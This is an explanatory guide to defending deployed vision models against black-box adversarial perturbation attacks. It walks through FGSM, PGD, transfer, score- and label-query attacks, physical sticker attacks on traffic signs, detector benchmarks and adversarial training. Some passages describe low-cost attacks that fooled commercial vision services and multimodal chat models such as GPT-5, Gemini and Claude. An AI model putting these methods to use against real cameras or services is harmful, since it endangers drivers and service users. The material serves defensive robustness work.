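# Defending Deployed Vision Models against Black-Box Perturbation Attacks: Adversarial Training, Ensembles and Version Checks

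## What a black-box perturbation attack is

A perturbation attack is a deliberate change to an image, or to an object in front of a camera, that makes a computer-vision model misread it. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. The change may be too faint for a person to see, such as a slight shift in the brightness of every pixel, or visible but harmless-looking, such as a few stickers on a stop sign. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no access to the model's internals. Outsiders usually lack this access because companies seldom publish the models that run in their cars, cameras and online services.

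The problem is older than today's neural networks. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists work from 2004 on fooling spam filters. It also credits two research groups with independently finding, in 2013, an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks. Many of the defences that followed failed once they faced stronger attacks.

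### The perturbation and its budget

An image classifier takes an image x and returns one label from a fixed list. A loss function L measures how wrong the answer is: it is close to zero when the model gives the correct label y with high confidence, and large when the model is confident of something else. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ until the loss is small on the training images. The attacker leaves θ alone and looks for a change δ to the image that makes the loss large. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, write the attacker's problem as:

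maximise L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The infinity norm of δ, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the image. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. This is the untargeted form, in which the attacker accepts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label.

A digital colour image usually stores three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Papers tend to rescale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of ε = 8/255 lets each one move by at most 8 steps on the original scale. An attacker may turn an orange pixel with the values (200, 120, 40) into anything between (192, 112, 32) and (208, 128, 48), a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in each colour. A value of 250 can rise only to 255. The budget doesn't limit how many pixels change, so the attacker may alter all 150,528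 numbers in an image of 224 × 224 pixels, a common input size.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained why a small perturbation can change a model's output. Much of what a neural network computes behaves like a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose the sum has n inputs, and the weights have an average absolute value of m. If the attacker changes every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε·m·n. Larger images have more inputs, so the effect on the sum grows even though the limit per pixel stays the same. Random noise of the same strength has far less effect because it raises the sum at some pixels and lowers it at others, and these changes mostly cancel. A model can therefore tolerate camera noise and still fail against an adversarial perturbation that is no stronger.

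Other studies measure the budget with the ℓ2 norm, which limits the square root of the summed squared changes and so permits a large change at a few pixels or a small change at every pixel. Still others limit how many pixels can change. A robustness figure applies only to the norm and ε used in the test. Good results at 4/255 don't show that a model is robust at 16/255, let alone against a sticker.

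### Computing the attack with full access

A white-box attack uses the target model's own weights and gradients. Few real attackers have access to these, and according to NIST, the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. Transfer attacks also run white-box methods on a model other than the target, and defenders train their models on the images these methods produce.

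The central quantity is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, ∇ₓL. It has one entry for every colour value, and the entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that value rose. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of each entry and takes a single step of full size:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

With ε = 8/255, nearly every value in the image goes up by 8 or down by 8. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give the update as:

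x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

Here α is the step size, and the projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to the limit. PGD computes a new gradient after each step, so it can change direction where the one-step method would overshoot.

Taking several steps makes FGSM much stronger. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) attacked ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, on 1,000 images at ε = 16/255. FGSM caused errors on 49.2% of the images, and a ten-step version caused errors on 99.6%. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This conjecture is a large part of why PGD became the usual attack to train against.

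### Attacking without access

An attacker can prepare a transfer attack without any information from the target. The attacker downloads or trains a surrogate model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and submits the resulting image to the target. The image often fools both models, since models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between classes.

The attack that works best on the surrogate may transfer poorly. In the test by Wang, Ge and colleagues, the one-step images fooled a second network, VGG-16, 54.6% of the time, and the ten-step images only 36.5%, because the extra steps had fitted the perturbation too closely to ResNet-50. Newer methods counter this by averaging gradients over many points near the image, transforming the image between steps, or attacking several surrogates at once. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) used the first technique in *Enhancing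 Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, again starting from ResNet-50 at 16/255. They fooled DenseNet-121, which has a related design, on 95.9% of images, and a vision transformer, which has a quite different one, on 60.2%. They could force a label of their choice on only 28.6% and 3.4% of images, respectively. Images they computed on three ordinary classifiers also cut average accuracy from 79.2% to 47.5% across five commercial chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

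A query attack uses the target's outputs. When a service returns scores ("stop sign, 0.93"), the attacker can alter the image slightly, check whether the score falls, and keep the alterations that lower it. With enough of these comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack of this type on Google Cloud Vision and Amazon's Rekognition. Within 400 queries, the attack lowered the score of the correct class, sometimes to zero, by changing fewer than 50 pixels, with no limit on how much each pixel could change.

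When the service returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing until the label changes. Label-only attacks, also known as decision-based or hard-label attacks, therefore search for the decision boundary, where one label changes to another. The attacker picks a direction, perturbs the image far enough in that direction to change the label, and then repeatedly halves the interval to find the distance to the boundary. The attacker then varies the direction, keeping the variations that bring the boundary closer, until the perturbation fits the budget. The Boundary Attack pioneered this approach, and *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) made it work with fewer queries by estimating the gradient at the boundary.

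Label-only attacks had a reputation for needing many queries. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still reports that they take up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, which makes them detectable. The best recent attacks need far fewer. The attack in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of images within 100 queries and on 97.5% within 1,000, at ε = 0.05, or about 13 steps on the 0–255 scale. HopSkipJump reached 20.5% within 1,000 queries. On four commercial labelling services, including Google's, the new attack needed roughly 10 to 20 queries. Hiding scores therefore protects a company less than it would have a few years ago.

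The number of queries matters because providers limit how fast users can send them. According to *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025), Microsoft's Azure Face service allows 20 calls a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. An attack of 20,000 queries would take almost 17 hours on the free tier and about 33 minutes on a paid one, while an attack of 100 queries would take five minutes even on the free tier. Attacks can also be inexpensive. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) describes one that uses a model's answers to guide a transfer attack. With 61 queries per image, it succeeded on 90% of attempts against GPT-5, 79% against Google's Gemini and 59% against Anthropic's Claude. A version with 121 queries cost between 15 and 21 US cents per image.

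An attacker can deliver a perturbation by altering a physical object, but still has to compute the pattern by one of the routes above. The pattern must also still work after being printed and when seen from different distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers therefore optimise it over many simulated views at once, a technique called expectation over transformation. A per-pixel budget doesn't usefully limit this kind of attack, because a black sticker on a white sign changes the pixels it covers almost completely. The practical limits are the size of the sticker and whether anyone would remove it.

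### Which route suits which target

| Route | What the attacker needs | Cloud service | Camera product | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | A surrogate for the same task | Realistic | Realistic with a printed or displayed pattern | The most realistic route, with a printed pattern |
| Queries that return scores | Many submissions and visible scores | Realistic where the service returns scores | Rare, since few products show scores | Unrealistic |
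| Queries that return a label | Many submissions and a visible decision | Realistic | Slow, but possible for someone who owns a unit | Very slow, at about one drive past the sign per query |

A cloud service is the most exposed of the three, because anyone with an account can upload exact pixel values and read the reply. The user of a face-recognition door lock can only hold something up to the lens. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about sensor-only devices, though it also lists an attack that intercepts the camera's data before the operating system processes it. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) argues that transfer is the realistic threat to cars, because manufacturers keep their sign-recognition software closed and nobody has a general method for reverse-engineering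 it. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports an early transfer attack, in which printed signs made in black-box mode deceived the sign recognition of one commercial vehicle.

Real attackers may not compute their perturbations at all. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Researchers examined 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. A defender who tests only against computed noise would miss these attacks.

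### How a detector differs from a classifier

A classifier gives one answer for the whole image, but an object detector returns a rectangular box, a class label and a confidence score for each object it finds. One-stage detectors such as the YOLO family predict all of this in a single pass, while two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN first propose regions and then classify them. Software then discards boxes below a confidence threshold and, in most designs, removes duplicate boxes around the same object.

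To score a detector, testers first decide when a predicted box counts as correct. They divide the area shared by the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two cover, a ratio called intersection over union. If the true box is 100 × 100 pixels and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far right, the ratio is 8,000 / 12,000, or 0.67. The prediction then counts as correct at an overlap threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for each class as the area under the precision–recall curve. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of these values over all classes, and often over several overlap thresholds.

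An attack on a detector can succeed in more ways than an attack on a classifier. It can make an object vanish (called a hiding attack in research on road signs), give it the wrong label, or produce an object that does not exist (an appearing attack). Some attacks only shift the boxes. PhantomSponges, which Winter and colleagues list, floods the duplicate-removal step with phantom objects, which also slows the detector. Mean average precision (mAP) combines these errors in one score, so Winter and colleagues score localisation and classification separately. Because mAP also averages over classes, it can hide a failure on one of them. In a detector with 80 classes, average precision for stop signs could fall from 0.8 to zero and mAP would drop by only 0.01, so anyone defending a sign recogniser needs the average precision for each sign.

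### From the camera to the dashboard

Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) is the vehicle function that finds and reads road signs through a camera. Wang, Xie and colleagues found direct evidence that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States use it. A camera behind the windscreen streams frames to a neural network, which detects signs in each frame. Other software uses these detections to decide which sign currently applies, and the dashboard shows the result. In many cars, this software also keeps each detected sign in memory until the vehicle has passed it.

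The driver's display therefore differs from the detector's raw output. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested three cars with speed-limit recognition, and all three showed the new limit only when the car was halfway past the sign. This makes sense because the limit applies from there on, but a stop sign has to appear before the car reaches it. An attack that disrupts detection in some frames may not change the display.

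Some vehicles act on the detector's output as well as displaying it. In *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems*, Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri describe how an autonomous vehicle passes that output directly to planning and control software with little human oversight, so a misread sign can cause a wrong manoeuvre.

### The three defences

Adversarial training adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, so the model learns to minimise the same loss that the attacker tries to maximise. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision, in the hope that an image that fools one will not fool the others. Version-aware validation retests robustness for each new version of the model and its software and compares the results with the previous version's case by case, because an update can introduce new errors.

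## Setting the threat model and measuring the undefended model

To judge a defence, a tester needs a threat model, which is a description of the attacker, and the model's scores against that attacker, both recorded before anyone installs the defence. For example, in their benchmark, Winter and colleagues at the French research organisation CEA ran four attacks on seven object detectors trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. They used the test images of VOC2007, an older collection whose object classes COCO also covers.

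### What the attacker can see, query and touch

NIST's taxonomy describes attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. The OECD's summary of it defines a goal as the system property the attacker wants to break, which can be availability, integrity or privacy. A misread road sign is a loss of integrity. A detector that slows down under a flood of phantom objects has lost both integrity and availability. Vassilev, who co-wrote the taxonomy, lists capabilities that include control over the training set, the model or the source code, and query access. Of these, a black-box attacker has at most query access.

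*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), which tests medical-imaging models, describes its threat model in a single paragraph, as an untargeted transfer attack with a per-pixel limit of ε. A product needs a more specific description. The checklist below uses a car's sign-reading camera as its example. In the checklist, "backbone" means the large front part of a detector, which turns pixels into maps of visual features. The rest of the network works out boxes and labels from those maps.

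| Decision | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| See | The outputs that reach the attacker: scores, labels, a display or nothing | The dashboard display |
| Query | How many inputs the attacker can try, and how fast | A few dozen drives past a sign |
| Touch | Image files, objects in view, lighting or the camera's data link | The face of a sign and the space around it |
| Know | Design details that are public or easy to guess | The likely type of backbone |
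| Surrogates | Models the attacker could use as stand-ins | Public detectors, at least one with the product's type of backbone |
| Aim | Hide, relabel, invent, shift or slow | Hide a stop sign, or raise a speed limit |
| Budget | Norm and ε for image files, covered area for objects | 8/255 in digital tests, a fifth of the sign's face for stickers |
| Failure | The exact outcome that counts as a successful attack | No stop sign on the display before the car reaches it |

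Testers often skip the surrogate row, though it can determine the result. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) measured each attack on all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 detectors of faked images. Attacks transferred better when the two models shared a backbone or training data. Some also transferred between less similar models, so keeping a model's design secret doesn't establish that it is robust.

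The threat model should also set realistic limits on what the attacker knows. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023), a benchmark for classifiers, passes each adversarial image through the target model's official preprocessing, which the attacker doesn't know. For a product, this means running the finished adversarial image through the whole pipeline, including any cropping and resizing.

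### Fixing the budget

A setting of ε = 10 can mean different things in different attacks. EBAD, an attack that makes a detector mislabel objects, treats ε as a hard limit on the finished image. CAA, which has the same aim, applies it to each step of the computation, and the steps add up. Winter and colleagues measured what each attack actually did to the images, on the 0–255 scale:

| Attack and setting | Largest change to any value | ℓ2 distance | SSIM | LPIPS |
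|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD, ε = 10 | 10 | 4,224 | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| CAA, ε = 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| OSFD on YOLOv3, ε = 5 | 7 | 8,256 | 0.81 | 0.20 |
| PhantomSponges, ε = 70 | 90 | 9,746 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 30 | 12,339 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| EBAD, ε = 50 | 50 | 20,282 | 0.37 | 0.62 |

The last two columns estimate how different the images look. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a trained network and measures the distance between the internal activations they produce, so identical images score 0. Winter and colleagues prefer LPIPS because earlier research found that it matches human judgements better than pixel norms do.

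OSFD has the smallest maximum change in the table, yet its LPIPS is almost double that of EBAD at ε = 10, and Winter and colleagues also found it more visible by eye. Resizing probably explains part of this. OSFD works on a resized image, and Winter and colleagues took the maximum change at that size but the other measures after returning the image to its original dimensions. Resampling must have added to the difference, because VOC2007 photographs measure at most 500 × 500 pixels, and changing all 750,000 colour values by 7 would give an ℓ2 distance of only about 6,060, compared with the recorded 8,256.

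As a rough guide, they found perturbations hard to see below an LPIPS of 0.2 and plainly visible above 0.3, though they ran no formal study with human viewers. LPIPS also varies widely around its average. CAA at ε = 30, for example, has a mean of 0.31 and a standard deviation of 0.13, so a tester should inspect the most visible images individually.

A visible perturbation can still fail to transfer to other models. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, found that fooling several models and escaping human notice were largely separate goals. Still, *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) warns that one attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more. It also notes that ordinary image files store whole numbers, so rounding can undo a very small perturbation. Measuring the perturbation in the saved file,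 using ℓ2 and LPIPS as well as the maximum change, guards against both problems.

### Choosing attacks with different aims

Winter and colleagues picked recent attacks with public code. CAA and EBAD both change the labels a detector gives to objects. CAA exploits context, such as which objects usually appear together, and uses YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN jointly as surrogates. EBAD also combines surrogates, and adjusts their weights by querying a victim model's loss, which a product would rarely expose. To keep the transfer test realistic, the benchmark let EBAD query only one of its own surrogates. PhantomSponges adds phantom objects by applying a single perturbation to every image, and is designed to leave the real detections intact.

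OSFD accepts any error. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, designed it to attack the backbone's features instead of the detector's final output. In simplified form, it maximises:

Σ ( F(T(x_adv)) − k · F(x) )²

F gives the backbone's features, and the sum runs over all of them. T applies a small random rotation or resizing followed by blur, and k is 3. Features are strong on an object and close to zero in empty background. At the start of the attack, the features on the object are weaker than three times their clean values, so the attack increases the gap by weakening them further. Just outside the object, the random transformation moves some active features onto what was empty background, and there the attack increases the gap by strengthening them. The detector loses the object and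 often reports spurious boxes around it.

The transformations greatly improve transfer. With Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, OSFD left seven other detectors with an average mAP of 3.9 out of 100. Without the transformations, the average was 19.5.

Many attacks borrowed from image classification rotate or resize the image at each step. When they are used against a detector, the target boxes must move with the objects. *A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) found that correcting the misalignment between boxes and objects made such attacks substantially stronger against detectors. A tester who skips this correction will get a weak attack and overestimate the model's robustness.

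The benchmark contains no pure hiding attack because Winter and colleagues found no recent one with public code within their scope. This is a serious gap for anyone protecting stop signs. The AFOG attack from *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) has a hiding mode and could fill this gap. With full access, AFOG reduced twelve detectors to between 0.9 and 5.1 mAP. Winter and colleagues left it out because resizing the image undid most of its effect, so a tester should check that its perturbations survive the product's preprocessing.

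### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

Winter and colleagues add two metrics to mAP. For AP_loc, they merge all the classes into one and compute average precision as usual. A stop sign that the detector calls a speed-limit sign still counts as found, so the score reflects only whether the detector puts boxes in the right places. The classification success ratio (CSR) asks whether the labels are right. For each real object, the tester takes the most confident box that overlaps it sufficiently, here by more than 0.5, and checks its class:

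CSR = objects found with the correct class / all real objects

Suppose a detector correctly finds and labels all 100 signs in a test set, and an attack then changes the labels of 40 without moving their boxes. AP_loc stays at 100%, but CSR falls to 60%. If the attack hides those 40 signs instead, both scores fall to 60%. Winter and colleagues describe CSR as independent of localisation failures, but their formula counts every real object in the denominator, so a hidden object lowers it too. False boxes on empty road reduce AP_loc and leave CSR unchanged. Together, the two scores give a good indication of what the attack did, though a defender worried about invented signs should also count false boxes per image.

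On YOLOv3, EBAD at ε = 30 cut AP_loc by 19.5% and CSR by 51.0%, which fits an attack that relabels objects. OSFD cut AP_loc by 93.5%, to 5.2, and CSR by 70.2%, to 25.6. The detector still found and correctly labelled about a quarter of the objects, but it also produced so many false or badly placed boxes that AP_loc fell almost to zero.

Attack success rates are harder to compare because papers define success differently. In EBAD's evaluation, an attack succeeds when the chosen object takes the target label in a box with an overlap above 0.3. The evaluation of ASC, a hiding attack, uses an overlap of 0.5 and a confidence threshold that varies by detector. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* avoids success rates because a fair one often requires images that every model under test gets right before the attack, so adding a model can change the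 test set. Accuracy or mAP under attack doesn't have this problem.

### The undefended scores, by architecture

The next table gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost. An asterisk marks a detector that the attacker used as a surrogate, so that result is white-box. CAA and EBAD use ε = 30, and EBAD queried YOLOv3.

| Detector | Backbone | Clean mAP | CAA | EBAD | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN | OSFD from Mask R-CNN | PhantomSponges |
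|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | DarkNet-53 | 75.8 | 92.1* | 74.5* | 91.3* | 70.4 | 67.3 | 16.0* |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 78.9 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 | 88.7 | 18.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-50 | 79.3 | 95.7* | 72.5* | 90.7 | 95.7* | 89.8 | 17.2 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 80.3 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 | 89.8 | 18.4 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 86.9 | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 | 99.4* | 10.9 |
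| YOLOX | CSPNet | 87.5 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 | 76.1 | 19.1 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 89.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 | 40.2 | 2.3 |

These are relative losses, so DINO's 27.3% is a fall from 89.6 to about 65 mAP. The benchmark also reports AP_loc and CSR for each detector, but its Mask R-CNN row is identical to its FCOS row, almost certainly because of a copying error. That makes mAP the safer measure for comparing architectures.

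OSFD attacks generated on YOLOv3 reduced the mAP of every detector except DINO by more than 84%. Winter and colleagues attribute DINO's result to the difference between convolutional networks (CNNs), which build features by combining neighbouring pixels, and transformers, which use attention to relate distant parts of an image. The table only partly supports this explanation, because DETR, which puts a transformer on top of a convolutional backbone, lost 89.5% of its mAP, and Mask R-CNN, whose Swin-T backbone is itself a transformer, lost 85.5%.

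Backbone similarity explains more about how well an attack transfers. Ding and colleagues used VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone, to generate OSFD attacks. The attacks left three other ResNet-50 detectors, including DETR, with at most 0.5 mAP, while YOLOX kept 11.9 of its original 71.7. They concluded that similar backbones share weaknesses even when the rest of the detector differs. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a similar pattern. An attack on a Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone cut a Faster R-CNN with the same backbone from 30.2 to 8.8 mAP, but transfer was less evident between two Faster R-CNNs with different backbones.

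DINO also fits this account. Its largest mAP loss, 40.2%, came when the surrogate was the Mask R-CNN, whose Swin-T backbone is a smaller version of DINO's Swin-L. DINO still kept more than half of its mAP, so sharing a backbone family doesn't guarantee a successful transfer.

### Are newer detectors more robust?

DINO and YOLOX were the newest detectors in the benchmark and among the hardest to attack. Winter and colleagues acknowledge that they were hard to attack partly because nobody used either as a surrogate. Most public attack code runs on older software that doesn't include recent detectors, so researchers keep using the same few models as surrogates.

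White-box tests show that little of DINO's robustness comes from the model itself. Yahn and colleagues reduced the mAP of a DINO with a Swin-L backbone from 56.8 to 7.3 at ε = 8/255. In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) reduced it to 1.44 with the same budget and ten steps, by scrambling the attention inside the detector. Random noise of the same strength left it at 56.2. Both groups average mAP over overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so their clean scores are lower than those in the benchmark, which uses only 0.5.

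Attacks can also transfer to transformer detectors. Jayasundara and colleagues computed perturbations on DETR and applied them to a DINO, which fell from 49.2 to 12.2 mAP. Perturbations computed on the DINO lowered DETR from 42.1 to 12.4. Both detectors had ResNet-50 backbones, so the result doesn't show that the attack would transfer to a Swin-L DINO. According to Jayasundara and colleagues, *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that attacks transferred readily among DETR variants but much less effectively from DETR to Faster R-CNN.

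Results for visible patches are more mixed. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patches against roadside pedestrian detectors. Patches computed on YOLO models succeeded in 16% to 62% of attempts on Deformable DETR, a transformer detector, and in 4% to 30% on the convolutional Faster R-CNN. Patches computed on Deformable DETR fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time. In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), which attacks infrared cameras, patches computed on YOLOv3 succeeded about 60% of the time on Faster R-CNN, 26% on Deformable DETR and 14% on DETR. Transformers were harder to fool than Faster R-CNN in the infrared study but easier in the roadside study, so whether a detector is a transformer is a poor predictor of its safety.

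An attacker who can query the target may not need a good surrogate. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) describes an attack that uses only a detector's scores to choose a patch's position, texture and size within a fixed number of queries. The attack strongly suppressed detections by YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN and substantially suppressed those by YOLOS, a transformer.

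On this evidence, a modern detector gives some protection against attackers who rely on old public surrogates. That protection may not last, since anyone can download a DINO model and use it as a surrogate instead.

### Recording a baseline that does not flatter the model

Testing with too few attacks can hide a severe weakness. If Winter and colleagues had tested YOLOX only with CAA and EBAD, its worst loss would have been 12.1%, and a reader might have called it robust, but OSFD caused a loss of 84.3%. Testing only with older attacks can mislead in the same way. Yahn and colleagues list five attacks that other researchers had computed on surrogates. These lowered a Swin detector's mAP from 56.8 to between 42.3 and 50.7, even though their budgets were twice as large as AFOG's.

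Averages also hide weaknesses. In Winter and colleagues' eight attack settings, DINO's mean loss was 12.3%, less than a third of its worst loss. An attacker can pick the surrogate that works best, so each target's worst result belongs in the record beside its mean. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* makes the same argument about averaging over dissimilar pairs of models.

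Clean performance and white-box robustness can't replace a transfer test. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, found that high scores on unaltered images didn't imply robustness. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) found no correlation between white-box and black-box robustness. One YOLOv3 variant had the largest white-box loss in the study (43.38%) but the smallest black-box loss (4.41%). A team that ranked models by white-box score alone could therefore reject the one least affected by transfer attacks.

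The baseline should also separate the effect of the defence from that of ordinary retraining. Fine-tuning YOLOv3 on clean VOC2007 images alone raised its mAP under EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. A team that plans to retrain its model on adversarial images therefore needs two undefended scores, one from the current model and one from a copy retrained the same way on clean images. The team should keep the results for every image and class for both models, along with the attack code, settings and surrogates, so that a later test can repeat the attack exactly.

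## Adversarially training an image or traffic-sign classifier

An adversarially trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one and needs no extra hardware, but it takes longer to train and is usually somewhat less accurate on unperturbed images.

### The objective and the training loop

Mądry and colleagues changed the objective of ordinary training by replacing the loss on each image with the worst loss an attacker could cause within the budget:

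minimise over θ the average, over all (x, y), of [ max L(x + δ, θ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the defender's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the training loop approximates it with an attack, usually PGD:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images from the training set.
2. Shift each image by a random amount within the budget.
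3. Run k steps of PGD against the model's current parameters.
4. Pair each altered image with its correct label, and keep some clean images in the batch if the recipe calls for them.
5. Compute the loss on this batch and update θ to reduce it.
6. Discard the altered images and start again, because the updated model has different weak points.

Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, about as much work as an ordinary training update. With ten steps, each update therefore takes roughly eleven times as much computation. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) reports that adversarial training can take up to 40 GPU hours per model even for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny 32 × 32 images in ten classes.

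### What each choice costs

A larger ε protects against stronger perturbations but makes the task harder, since the model has to give one label to a wider range of images. Training with a small ε can make a model look robust when it isn't. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes an early study in which training on small perturbations distorted the model's gradients without making it robust, and an attacker got past the defence by doubling the budget. The choice of norm also matters. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten leading CIFAR-10 models and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between their usual scores and the worst case over several norms.

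The share of clean images sets the balance between the two goals. With a clean share of α, the loss becomes:

α · L(x, θ, y) + (1 − α) · L(x_adv, θ, y)

The objective of Mądry and colleagues corresponds to α = 0. Many recipes use 0.5, which favours clean performance more.

The best evidence on model size and training recipe comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks defended classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks with no settings for the tester to adjust. The next table gives scores that *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured for some of these models. All scores come from the same 1,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the scores under attack use ε = 4/255.

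| Model and year of its recipe | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, 2022 | 87.8 | 75.3 | 38.8 |
| WideResNet-50-2, 2020 | 68.9 | 70.5 | 40.0 |
| XCiT-S12, 2022 | 26.3 | 74.5 | 43.1 |
| XCiT-M12, 2022 | 46.4 | 75.3 | 47.0 |
| XCiT-L12, 2022 | 103.8 | 75.8 | 49.6 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem, 2023 | 22.8 | 73.4 | 49.5 |
| Swin-B, 2024 | 87.8 | 79.1 | 53.1 |
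| ConvNeXt-S with convolutional stem, 2023 | 50.3 | 75.0 | 53.6 |

Within the XCiT family, a model four times as large scored 6.5 points higher under attack. The two Swin-B models are the same size but differ by 14.3 points. A team with a fixed compute budget should therefore look for a better training recipe before moving to a larger model.

The effect of extra training data is harder to judge. In the leaderboard's rankings for CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, two WideResNet-34-10 models rank 20th and 21st. One was trained with a million additional synthetic images and kept 31.15% accuracy under attack, while the other was trained without them and kept 31.13%. Their methods also differ in other ways, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the data. On ImageNet, *VanillaBench* (2026) found that 29 of 30 robust models used no additional training data.

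Adversarial training still substantially reduces accuracy on clean images. The robust ImageNet models in *VanillaBench* score between 50% and 84% on clean images and between 26% and 64% under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the best undefended entry scores 91.0% on clean images. *VanillaBench* also found a substantial loss when it compared each robust model with an undefended one of the same or a similar architecture. A defender should therefore expect to lose some accuracy, although Djilani and colleagues suggest that very large models and heavy data augmentation (training on cropped, recoloured or blended copies of images) now prevent this loss.

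### Why one-step training left models open to transfer

Training on one-step attacks takes the least compute because they add only one pass per update. In early work on ImageNet, researchers at Google trained an Inception v3 classifier this way, with a perturbation budget of 16/256. Its error rate on clean images stayed at 22.0%. Under the one-step attack used in training, it misclassified 26.6% of images, compared with 69.6% for an ordinary Inception v3.

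Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) showed in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that this robustness was largely an illusion. They computed the same one-step attack on an undefended model, Inception v4, and tested the resulting images on the trained model. Its error rate rose to 36.3%, so the attack worked better without access to the trained model than with full access to it.

This can happen because training can reduce a model's loss on one-step examples either by making the model robust or by bending its loss surface sharply around each training image. In the second case, the gradient at the image points in a useless direction, so the attack produces harmless images. Researchers call this gradient masking. A transfer attack avoids the problem because it uses the undistorted gradient of another model.

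Two further tests support this explanation. When Tramèr and colleagues moved each image a small random distance before computing the gradient, the trained model's error rate rose from 26.6% to 64.8%. Attack images computed on the trained model were also weaker against other models. They caused errors on 31.1% of images in Inception v4, compared with 39.2% for attack images computed on the ordinary Inception v3.

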